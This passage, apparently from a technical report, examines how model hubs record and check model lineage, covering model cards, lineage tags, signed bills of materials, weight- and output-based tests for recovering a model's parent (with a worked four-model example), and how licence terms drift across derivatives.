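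Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% of the models had some safety-related content in theirs. Many of these safety sections only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any test or observed failure. Such a warning doesn't help a reader choose between two models, because it applies equally to both.

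Better documentation tends to go with more downloads, but not among the most popular models. Wu and colleagues found more links to code and research papers in the cards of popular models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared the wording of cards with a draft documentation standard from an industry consortium run by NIST, the US standards institute. In a sample of 100 models with up to 100,000 downloads, cards that matched the standard more closely tended to belong to models with more downloads (rank correlation 0.33). Among 39 of the most popular models, the correlation was about zero, and Chae and colleagues likewise found no relationship within their top 500. A developer with a good model and a paid team may also produce better cards, so these results don't show that a better card attracts users.

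### Why cards get shorter down the tree

Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's model card was, on average, about half as long as its parent's, or some 5,000 characters shorter. Around 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Fine-tunes and adapters accounted for these, which suggests that the text came from training tools.

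A short model card can be as good as a long one. Someone who quantizes Granite has no reason to repeat IBM's account of its training data if readers can find it through the link to the parent model. It would be enough to describe the conversion and how it affected the model's answers. Long passages copied from the parent's card can mislead readers, because the parent's test scores may not apply to the quantized model.

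However, this defence only works if every link in the chain is correct. With five generations, a reader may have to open five cards to learn what went into a model, and one missing tag hides every model above it. Laufer and colleagues found that cards are nearly universal within family trees, but that is largely because the lineage tag is stored in the card, so a derivative without a card usually can't appear in a tree. Derivatives as a whole are therefore probably less well documented than the study's comparison of parents and children suggests.

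### How a lineage tag can fail

Most often the tag is missing, sometimes because the uploader has never heard of it. In the hub discussion *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, Hugging Face employee julien-c suggested adding the tag to a model's card. The uploader said it looked awesome and promised to include it from then on.

When a model card has no lineage tag, its text may still name the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 derivatives, nearly all of them fine-tunes, whose cards had lost their metadata block. A simple program that searched the remaining text for the names of other models found the correct parent in 54.3% of cases. A hub could recover many parents this way at almost no cost. But it should expect a lower success rate on untagged models, because the benchmark used derivatives whose parents were already on record, and uploaders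 who fill in the tag are probably also more likely to name the parent in the text.

An uploader may instead name the root of the model tree and skip the immediate parent. Someone who fine-tunes a community version of Llama, for example, may well think of the result as a Llama model. Horwitz and colleagues read 500 random cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the cards with useful ancestry information named the immediate parent. If this rough estimate is right, only about a fifth of all the models in their study had cards that named it.

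Naming the root model instead of the direct parent is roughly true, but it makes faults harder to trace. If all 146 Granite derivatives named IBM's model as their parent, the tree would become a flat list. If one of the two influential fine-tunes then turned out to be faulty, its descendants would look the same as the other derivatives. Their users would get no warning, or everyone would get one, including those whose models had no connection with the fault.

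Someone who uploads a merge may name one parent and leave out another. Suppose an uploader merges the legal fine-tune with one for mathematics and lists only the legal one. The hub cannot detect the omission from the tag, so the merge will probably look like an ordinary fine-tune, and nobody will connect it with the mathematics model's problems or licence. There seems to be no published count of such omissions. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other derivatives, but a count based on tags could easily miss merges listed with a single parent.

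Finally, the tag may be false. Lan and colleagues report that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the true lineage. For instance, someone might use another model's card as a template and forget to change the parent. A fraudster could also name the wrong parent on purpose, either to hide a banned one or to benefit from the reputation of a famous one.

Established developers have also faced accusations about parentage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes an anonymous analysis from July 2025 that suggested Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. A year earlier, people had found that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. These disputes show that an uploader's word can't settle a question of parentage, even if the uploader is a large company.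 They don't show how often lineage tags are false, because they were about the developers' claims in general.

### Whether to make fields compulsory

The obvious remedy is to reject any upload with certain fields left blank, but compulsory forms could produce boilerplate and deter hobbyists, who make many of the derivatives that people find useful. Chae and colleagues address a similar objection from the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argued in 2011 that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform people, add costs and crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues respond that model cards, unlike nutrition labels or privacy notices, are for technically capable readers, and that weak voluntary documentation may lead governments to impose stricter rules.

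That response is reasonable for readers, but the objection applies equally to writers. A hobbyist who hasn't tested a model for bias won't learn more about its biases by filling in a required field on a form.

Boilerplate is already common on the hub, even though filling in a model card is voluntary. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in nearly 1.6 million cards and found that, leaving out common ones such as "the", the most frequent were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". Hugging Face's template puts "More Information Needed" under one heading after another and marks some lines as optional, so these words are probably frequent because uploaders left the template unfilled. Making all those headings compulsory would most likely replace the visible blanks with vague sentences, which are harder to detect.

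A hub could avoid most of this by requiring only that every uploader name the parent model, with "none" and "unknown" accepted as answers. People who fine-tune a model nearly always know which one they loaded, and typing its name takes less than a minute. Without the "unknown" option, uploaders who don't know may enter a plausible name, and a false name is worse than a blank. The answers would also distinguish derivatives whose uploaders forgot the tag from models trained from scratch.

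One question seems unlikely to deter someone who has just spent an afternoon training a model. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a hub could do so by asking a random half of new uploaders the question and comparing how many in each group complete the upload. The hub would also need to check the quality of the answers, because AI agents create a growing share of repositories and can fill in any form instantly, whether or not they have the right information.

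Hubs could save more demanding questions for models that other people rely on. For example, a hub might ask for test results and known faults once a model has ten derivatives or 10,000 downloads. In the Granite family, most of this work would fall to IBM and the two uploaders whose models had many descendants. Chae and colleagues instead suggest stricter disclosure for more capable models. That makes sense for dangerous abilities, but it would miss a small, popular model whose origin is poorly recorded.

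### What software can fill in

Training tools already have much of the information that uploaders forget to include. According to Hugging Face, many of the libraries connected to the hub add metadata automatically when someone uploads a model. A tool that loads a model from the hub can record its exact name and version. This would also prevent uploaders from naming the root model by mistake, because the tool has loaded the immediate parent. Merging software is even better placed to record lineage, because it needs a complete list of the models to produce a merge.

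Automatic filling takes a hobbyist no effort, so it largely avoids the objection to compulsory forms. It fails when someone loads a model from a local folder, as the lawyer did, or deletes the metadata afterwards. The tool may record details such as the learning rate, but it can't record why someone trained the model or where the model fails.

Other people can suggest corrections to the cards of models already on the hub. In *Add metadata and improve model card* (nielsr), for instance, a Hugging Face employee proposed adding the licence, library, task and parent model to someone else's model card, a change the uploader could accept with a click. Bin Adil and Aamir mention a volunteer campaign that asked the community to fill in metadata by hand. Manual correction works well for prominent models but can't keep up with the thousands of new ones that appear every day.

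Statistical prediction can handle larger numbers. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a program that uses a model's other metadata to predict missing fields, including how a derivative reuses its parent. If a tree connects two models but doesn't record that one is a quantized copy of the other, the program can often supply the missing label. Its accuracy reached 98.9% at best. A hub should still mark such labels as predictions, because even a 1.1% error rate would produce 11,000 wrong labels in a million, and without a mark they would look like statements from the uploaders.

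A language model could also write the whole card, an idea that *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) and *MetaGAI* both pursue. This could save an uploader an hour of work, especially if the code and a research paper already contain the facts. But a language model can't supply results for a test that nobody ran. Given the files of the clinic's medical fine-tune, it might write a fluent section on limitations without mentioning that the model had become less cautious. If the section were empty, readers would at least know that nobody had checked. Machine-written cards are therefore most useful for organising recorded facts, with a link to each source and "not tested" where no record exists.

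### Bills of materials and signed models

A model card mainly helps a person understand one model, so companies that use hundreds of models need records their software can search. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to find every affected product. An AI bill of materials is the equivalent for a model, listing its parent, datasets, licence and supporting software.

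Erfan and colleagues used a free generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, to produce bills of materials from the hub's existing documentation. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. All of them had the required technical fields, such as a serial number, so they looked valid even when they lacked most of what a buyer would want to know. A generator that relies on the model card can't identify a parent model that the uploader never named.

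It would be better to create the bill of materials during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that does this by recording the datasets, software environment and resulting files as training runs. It also produces a hash of the files, a short code calculated from their contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a later user can check whether they have exactly the same files.

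The system then signs the record with the developer's secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the signature covers the hashes of the weights and the card, a user can confirm that the key's holder approved both and that nobody has altered either since. Chae and colleagues propose signing model cards and having hubs pass ancestry information from each model to its derivatives. This would help when someone copies a model to another site, or when an impostor uploads altered weights under a well-known developer's name. Signing needn't burden hobbyists, since an upload tool could create the key and sign automatically, and a key can belong to a pseudonym.

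However, a signature doesn't guarantee that a model card is accurate, because an uploader can sign a card that names the wrong parent. The parent's signature also doesn't carry over to a derivative, because even a harmless quantization changes the files and therefore the hash. Some of the systems that Erfan and colleagues describe also use secure hardware to attest to what happened during training. These give much stronger evidence, but only if the developer uses them from the start, which few hobbyists with a gaming graphics card are likely to do. For the millions of models already online, the remaining way to check a declared parent is to compare the weights.

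## Checking or recovering a model's parent from its weights and outputs

An auditor who doubts a lineage tag can test it by comparing the models' weights. Light fine-tuning changes the parent's weights only slightly, so two related models have nearly the same number in nearly every position. Models trained from scratch start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights, even if they have the same shape and learn from the same data.

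A common way to compare two lists of weights is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the original Mistral 7B with a copy whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, and still got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

### Rebuilding a family tree

Horwitz and colleagues developed a method that rebuilds a whole model tree from weights alone. It starts by measuring the distance between every two models:

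d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

The distance between two models with the same number of layers is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights in each layer, averaged over all layers. Unrelated models are far apart, so a standard clustering program can sort models into families. Within one family of 21 models, the distance had a 0.99 correlation with the number of steps between models in the family tree.

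For models made with LoRA, the program measures the distance between two models by the rank of the difference between their weights, taking the largest value in any layer. A rank-16 adapter changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank 16 at most, while the difference between two such fine-tunes of the same parent can have a rank of up to 32. In a test on LoRA models of varying ranks, the program recovered every link with this distance, but only 78% with the ordinary one.

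Distance can't show which of two models came first, since it is the same in both directions. For that, the method uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

k(u) = Σ E[(uₗ − μₗ)⁴] / (E[(uₗ − μₗ)²])²

Here, μₗ is the average weight in a layer, and E is an average over all the layer's weights. The fourth power makes outliers count heavily. Horwitz and colleagues found that this score rises while a model learns general abilities and falls while it specialises, so a parent should score higher than its fine-tunes.

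The last step combines both kinds of evidence into a cost for every possible link from a parent to a child:

M = D + λ(K ⊕ T)

D contains the distances. K is 1 if the proposed parent has a lower kurtosis than the proposed child, and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the child came from further general training and 0 if it came from specialised fine-tuning. The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other, but not both", so T reverses the kurtosis rule for general training. For ordinary fine-tunes, T is 0, and the formula adds a penalty λ to any link that seems to have parent and child reversed. Horwitz and colleagues set λ to 0.3 times the average distance, but other factors up to 5 gave nearly the same results. An algorithm then looks for the set of links with the lowest total distance, including penalties, that gives every model except one exactly one parent. This set is called a minimum directed spanning tree,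 and the model without a parent is its root.

### A worked example with four models

Suppose an auditor finds four models of the same shape, P, Q, R and S, all with empty model cards. P is in fact the base model. Q is a legal fine-tune of P, R is a housing-law fine-tune of Q, and S is a mathematics fine-tune of P. The auditor has only the weights, and measures these distances (all numbers here are invented):

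| Pair | P–Q | P–R | P–S | Q–R | Q–S | R–S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The kurtosis scores are 9.0 for P, 8.2 for Q, 7.9 for R and 8.0 for S. A model from another family might be 60 away from all four, so the clustering step would have set it aside. With zeros for each model's distance to itself, the 16 entries of D average 2.875, and 0.3 times this gives a penalty of 0.86. The costs are then:

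| Proposed parent | Child P | Child Q | Child R | Child S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 3.00 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Q | 3.86 | – | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| R | 4.46 | 2.86 | – | 6.26 |
| S | 4.86 | 5.86 | 5.40 | – |

With P as the root, the lowest-scoring parent is P for S, Q for R, and R for Q. But Q and R can't be each other's parent, so the algorithm breaks the loop with the change that adds least to the total score, making Q a child of P with a score of 3.00. The total for the tree is then 3.00 + 2.00 + 4.00 = 9.00. The lowest total with Q or S as the root is 9.86, and with R it is 10.72, so the auditor correctly concludes that P is the base model.

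The distances determined most of the tree, but not its root. Without the penalty, all four trees would have the same total, 9.00. If P's kurtosis had been 8.1, just below Q's, instead of 9.0, the auditor would have named Q as the base model.

### Finding out which model came first

Horwitz and colleagues tested their method mainly on image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves. It recovered between 83% and 100% of the links between models, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Setting 90% of the weights to zero lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, and quantizing half of the models lowered it by less than one. The method also correctly placed four of five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. However, the researchers gave the program the number of model families and the kind of training each model had received.

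Kurtosis did much worse on language models from the hub. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 176 models from 16 families. It correctly identified which model was the parent in 74.4% of parent–child pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and the full tree method found the base model in only three of the 16 families. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and took the true parents from uploaders' declarations, but these results are too poor for an auditor to rely on kurtosis alone.

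Their own method uses a third model from the same family as a witness. To decide which of two models is the parent, the auditor takes the directions from each model to the other and to the witness, then picks the model where the cosine between those directions is lower. Different fine-tunes of one parent usually move the weights in unrelated directions, so the cosine at the parent should be close to 0. In the four-model example, P, Q and S form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and a right angle at P. With S as the witness, the cosine is 0 at P and 3/5, or 0.6, at Q, where both directions lead back towards P. The auditor therefore picks P as the parent.

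With one witness, this rule gave the right direction in 95.3% of decisions, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the base model in all 16 families. The rule can fail when a child has changed much less than the witness, or when the two have changed in similar ways. It requires ρ < a/(2b), where ρ is the cosine between the two changes, a is the size of the child's change and b is the size of the witness's.

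The choice of witness also matters. If the auditor uses R instead of S, the cosine is 0.83 at P and 0 at Q, so the rule wrongly identifies Q as the parent of P. This happens because R descends from Q. The problem doesn't arise in families made up of a base model and its direct fine-tunes, which were nearly all the families in the study. Li and colleagues don't claim that their method can rebuild complex trees. The method was also less accurate at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

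### Testing whether two models share a starting point

A licence dispute may depend on whether two models are related at all. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this that requires the full weights of both models.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each doing a small part of the calculation. Their order is arbitrary, because reordering them doesn't change the model's answers. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 1 of the first is no more likely to resemble unit 1 of the second than unit 700. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs line up, 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on. If a layer had only four units, unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance once in 24 tries, but with thousands of units, chance is not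 a plausible explanation.

The test measures the alignment with a rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and π(i) is the partner of unit i. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. The program converts r into a p-value, the probability that two independent models would line up at least this well, and combines the p-values from all layers.

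Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B design. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number a computer normally stores. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what its ancestor Llama 2 had received. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

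A tiny p-value shows that two models share a starting point, but not which is the parent or whether both descend from a third. The p-value is valid only for models of the same design whose units nobody has deliberately reordered. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a second version of the test that first matches up the units. This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

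### Testing a model through its outputs

If a company offers a model only as an online service, an outsider can't inspect the weights but can still compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random text fragments to the suspect model g and its possible parent f, and record the next token from each. The match rate over T prompts is:

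μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. A match rate of 50% means little by itself, since any two competent models will often agree. The test therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are certainly not its parents. If the suspect matches its possible parent on 52% of prompts and the closest control on 31%, the suspect and the possible parent are probably related.

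The match rate must exceed that of every control by more than chance would explain. With ten controls, the strongest of the ten comparisons needs a p-value of at most 0.005, the next at most 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the weakest. These thresholds come from the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the overall risk of a chance result to 5%.

On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were right, and it found 80–90% of the true parents. With more prompts, it found more true parents but also more false ones, because it began to detect similarities unrelated to descent, such as similar training data. When the test used only four random controls from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the parents it identified were right. *Witness Overlap* reports a better result on its own 176 models, where the test found 146 of 160 true relationships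 and made one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a similar test that needs only text from the suspect model, though the tester must have the possible parent's full next-token scores.

Some services also report how likely the model considers a given text. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use this to recover direction as well. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more likely, and later fine-tunes inherit much of that gain. For each task, the method calculates how much more likely the examples are under model m than under a possible parent f. It then scores the pair:

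s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest gains, and δₘᵢₙ is the smallest gain, or the largest loss if there is one. A true parent should differ from its child by a gain on just one task. Suppose R has gained 0.4 on housing law compared with Q and nothing on the other tasks, which gives Q a score of 0.4. Compared with P, R has gained 0.5 on general law and 0.4 on housing law, so P scores only 0.1. Compared with S, it has the same two gains but has lost 0.6 on mathematics, so S scores −0.1. Q is therefore the most likely parent.

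Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 small trees of models that they built themselves. It identified the right parent for 74% of models when they had the actual training examples and 56% when they used other examples of the same tasks, compared with about one in six for guessing. The method also requires knowing the root and all the fine-tuning tasks, and having every model in the tree. An auditor with access to the weights would do better to use them, since a simple tree built from weight distances recovered every link in the same trees, though not the direction of the links.

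| Test | What the tester needs | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree recovery (Horwitz and colleagues) | All weights and the kind of training | Four sets of 105 image classifiers | 83–100% of links right |
| Witness test (Li and colleagues) | All weights of a known family | 176 language models | 95.3% of directions right |
| Independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | All weights of two models | 210 pairs | All 69 related pairs found |
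| Sampled weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | 100–300 MB from a 7B model | 15 models against 8 possible parents | All 13 true parents found, no false ones |
| Output test (Nikolić and colleagues) | Next tokens | Over 600 models | 90–95% of named parents right, 80–90% of true ones found |
| Likelihood test (Ogawa and colleagues) | Likelihoods, the root and the tasks | 25 trees of 7 or 9 models | 74% of parents right, or 56% without the training examples |

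### Why testing thousands of candidates produces false parents

Most of these results come from small sets of candidates, but a hub looking for an undeclared parent has many more to consider. If it compares one upload with 10,000 unrelated models using a test with a 1% false-positive rate, it should expect about 100 false matches. If the true parent is also among the candidates and the test finds it, the hub has about 101 matches and no way to tell which is correct.

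One remedy is a stricter threshold, and another is a cheap first filter. Models with different numbers of layers or differently sized tables are rarely parent and child, and a program can read those sizes in a moment. If only 200 of the 10,000 candidates have the same shape as the upload, the expected number of false parents falls fiftyfold:

| False-positive rate | False parents among 10,000 candidates | Among 200 of the same shape |
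|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2,400 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.0005% | 0.05 | 0.001 |

At the strictest threshold, the hub would have at most a 5% chance of naming even one false parent among 10,000 candidates. The test by Zhu and colleagues can meet this threshold easily because its p-values for related models are very small. A simpler version compares the real distance with the distances after 99 random reorderings, so its p-value never falls below 1 in 100. It would need about 200,000 reorderings to meet the threshold.

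A test without an exact p-value requires measuring its false-positive rate on a large set of unrelated model pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs, but a test with a true false-positive rate of 1% would produce that result by chance about one time in three. Confirming a rate of 0.0005% would take roughly 600,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches.

Cisco, the network equipment company, publishes a free Model Provenance Kit that screens models by architecture before comparing their weights. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), its database covers about 150 base models in 45 families. The kit's final score ignores similarities between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Two models can share a tokenizer without either deriving from the other, as StableLM and Pythia do.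 But screening by architecture would exclude the true parent of a model from which someone had removed layers.

Another approach tests the candidates as a group. Nikolić and colleagues pick the candidate that agrees most with the suspect, then check whether it clearly agrees more than all the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a similar step, each time moving the closest candidate to a list of probable ancestors, until none of the remaining candidates stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. The mathematical guarantee covers only the risk of missing an ancestor, but few unrelated models got onto the list in these tests.

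Even a low false-positive rate would produce many false matches across a whole hub. If Hugging Face compared each of its about 2,500 daily uploads with 150 base models, a rate of 1 in 2,400 would produce about 156 a day. Accusing those uploaders of hiding a parent would be unfair, so the hub could instead ask them whether the suggested parent is correct.

Checking a declared parent is easier than recovering an unknown one because there is only one candidate, but the test can still miss a true relationship. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lineage tags are false, and an output test misses 14 of every 160 true relationships, as in the *Witness Overlap* trial. The test would fail to confirm about 86 of the 980 correct tags. Even if it caught all 20 false tags, more than four in five of the tags that failed would come from honest uploaders. Since the weights are public, the hub should use a weight test instead.

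### Where the tests weaken

Merges don't fit into a tree that allows each model only one parent. If someone averages Q and S from the example, the merge is exactly 2.5 away from each of P, Q and S, so no one can tell from its distances which of them went into it. Bin Adil and Aamir look for the mixture of possible parents that best reproduces the merge's weights, with shares that add up to 100%. For one merge with a published recipe, they recovered the shares to within about one percentage point. This works only if the right parents are among the candidates, and the shares are unreliable when two parents are too similar.

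In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, so the new model inherits no weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a weight test designed to separate such models from true descendants. The distinction is correct for tracing where weights came from, but a distilled model can still pick up faults from the other model's answers, so a negative result doesn't rule them out.

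Heavy retraining gradually weakens the evidence. Weight tests can still work after a great deal of it, as they did for Llemma, but Nikolić and colleagues expect output tests to miss models that now behave very differently from their parents. Quantization has little effect on weight comparisons but is more of a problem for output tests. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output tests unreliable at detecting when someone has swapped a model for a quantized copy. The paper also describes a stricter check by Liu and Tsai, who try to reproduce a quantized file bit for bit from the publisher's full-precision file.

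Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange or alter its weights while preserving its behaviour. Some tests withstand the known ways of doing this, but Bin Adil and Aamir warn that no tool is guaranteed to catch every disguise. Others may claim a relationship that doesn't exist. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a person who passes off a model's grandparent as its parent to take credit for the model. Their test checks whether the change in the weights is consistent with the change in the model's knowledge, but it depends on a trusted platform having kept the parent's starting weights.

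If someone uploads an adapter without naming its base model, an auditor has no full weights to compare. The adapter's size narrows down the possible bases. The auditor could then load the adapter on each candidate and see which one performs the adapter's task best, although two closely related bases might do about equally well.

Developers could make a model's parent easier to identify by marking their models before release. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic records of training and watermarks built into the weights, though neither helps with models already online.

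### Whether hubs run these checks

No hub appears to run such tests routinely. Shang and colleagues write that current platforms often lack effective ways to verify lineage. Ogawa and colleagues write that no mechanism exists for checking a declared parent. The existing tools are maintained by people outside the hubs. Anyone can run Cisco's kit, and Bin Adil and Aamir offer a scanner on Hugging Face, with a reference database of 37 base models.

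Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. The scanner reads a sample of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights in about two minutes on an ordinary laptop. At that speed, four computers running continuously could handle 2,500 uploads a day, and one could scan the 44,000 most popular models in about two months. Larger models would take longer, but the hub already has the files, so it wouldn't need to download them.

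A hub would need to present the results more carefully. *Training Leaves Traces* warns that a score alone doesn't prove ownership or wrongdoing, and that some developers may reasonably expect to stay anonymous. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given model, and gives no firm answer when its estimated probability is below 90%. A hub could show that wording next to the uploader's own lineage tag and let the uploader respond before changing anything.

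## Keeping licence terms attached to derivatives

A parent model's licence may limit what people can do with the derivative. But on a hub, each uploader picks the licence label for their own model, and nothing stops them from picking one that the parent's licence rules out.

### What each kind of licence requires

| Kind | Examples | Duties of someone who publishes a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD | Include the licence text and keep copyright notices |
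| Copyleft | GPL, CC BY-SA | Release the derivative under the same licence; the GPL also requires source code |
| Non-commercial or no-derivatives | CC BY-NC, CC BY-ND | Credit the author; NC forbids commercial use, and ND forbids publishing modified versions at all |
| Custom community licence | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Pass on the agreement, its notices and its list of forbidden uses; Llama 3.1 also requires a name that begins with "Llama" |
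| Responsible AI licence (RAIL) | OpenRAIL-M | Pass on the list of forbidden uses |

An uploader has to check the licence of the exact model, because terms can differ within a family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study that used several open models, lists the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion version under a non-commercial research licence. Licence names can also mislead. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that some Kimi and Mistral models use a "Modified MIT License" whose changes make it no longer open source.

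The analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models and found that nearly 70% had no licence. Where copyright applies, only the owner has permission to use such a model by default. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found permissive licences on 61.4% and use restrictions on 21.2%, so the duty to pass on restrictions affects many of the models that people are most likely to build on.

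### A restricted model behind two permissive labels

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Google's Gemma 2 to write stories and uploads the result with an Apache 2.0 label left over from an earlier project. Someone else merges it with another Gemma 2 fine-tune and copies the label. A company then finds the merged model and wants to use it in a paid app for interactive romance stories.

According to the model's licence label, the company could do almost anything with it. But the hobbyist couldn't grant more rights than Google had given them, since, as RedMonk puts it, "you may not convey rights you yourself do not have". If Google's terms apply, the company may still charge for the app, because Gemma's terms allow commercial use. It would have to give a copy of the terms to anyone it passes the model to, and it couldn't offer sexually explicit stories, which Google's policy forbids.

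If the base model's licence had prohibited commercial use, the company couldn't sell the app even after correcting the two labels. It would need a different model or separate permission from the base model's owner.

The merge's own page does not show the problem. If both uploaders filled in the lineage tag, the company can click through to Gemma and read the terms. If not, the settings file will probably list the architecture as "gemma2", and comparing the weights could confirm the relationship. The company's usual licence scanner is unlikely to help. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that such tools track software packages and that none can automatically trace licences through datasets, models and applications. The company might therefore not learn of Gemma's terms until a lawyer for a customer or Google raises them.

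### How often licences change

Laufer and colleagues found that the licence labels differed in 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs in their snapshot of the hub. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive or copyleft ones. When a derivative dropped Gemma's licence, the new label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither includes Gemma's restrictions, so some of these changes conflict with the parent's terms. Other changes are harmless. For example, someone who fine-tunes an MIT model may normally release the result under Apache 2.0 if they keep the MIT notice.

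*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* checked whether the licences along chains of models were compatible. Its rules flag, for example, a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use. Of 250 distinct licence sequences, 34.8% broke at least one rule. This is not the share of models with a conflict, because a sequence that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 30,000 times. At least 92% of the 60,965 chains had the same licence throughout, so at most 8% could have contained a conflict.

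Other audits follow licences from datasets into models and from models into applications on GitHub. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) examined 760,460 models and called for better licence management. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 1.6 million models and their use in applications. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from 12,180 code repositories and traced the models and datasets they depend on.

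| Audit | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 320,065 parent–child pairs | Compared labels | 15% differed |
| *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* | 60,965 chains of models | Applied rules to neighbouring licences | 34.8% of distinct sequences conflicted |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 79,667 dataset–model and 362,424 model–application links | Looked up each pair in a compatibility table | 17.5% and 35.5% conflicted |
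| Wang and colleagues | 68,778 chains | Compared what each licence permits, forbids and requires | 52% conflicted |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 4,077 models with permissive labels | Searched the files for licence text and a copyright notice | 95.8% lacked the text; 3.2% had both |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | 232,270 dataset–model–application chains | Compared labels in seven categories | Under 7% of each restrictive category survived, against 95.1% for permissive |

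Measured rates of licence conflict depend heavily on the compatibility rules used. In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 35.5% of model–application links using their own compatibility table, but in only 3.2% of the same links using the European Commission's table and 1.1% using a table from an earlier study. Their own table catches real problems that the others miss because it includes rules for AI licences, which the others largely lack. But 85% of the conflicts it found involved permissively licensed applications using models with custom or responsible-AI licences. Many such applications simply download the model from the hub when they run. A developer who puts an MIT licence on the application may be making no claim about the model, so 35.5% is probably too high as a rate of actual breaches.

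The 52% figure is even less reliable as a breach rate, because Wang and colleagues counted many missing licences as conflicts, along with combinations that developers generally consider acceptable. The most common conflict they counted between a model and its base was an Apache 2.0 model built on an MIT one.

The finding about missing notices is firmer because it required only searching the files. The hub's most-downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label but no full licence text. Owners don't break their own licence by leaving the text out, but anyone who redistributes the model then has to include a licence text they never received. Even when models were properly documented, only 5.75% of their 2,104 links to applications preserved the model's copyright notice.

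Four of the six audits in the table come from overlapping teams at Queen's University in Canada, so they aren't independent evidence. The drift towards permissive licence labels is still well supported, because Laufer and colleagues found it separately.

### Mistakes and deliberate relabelling

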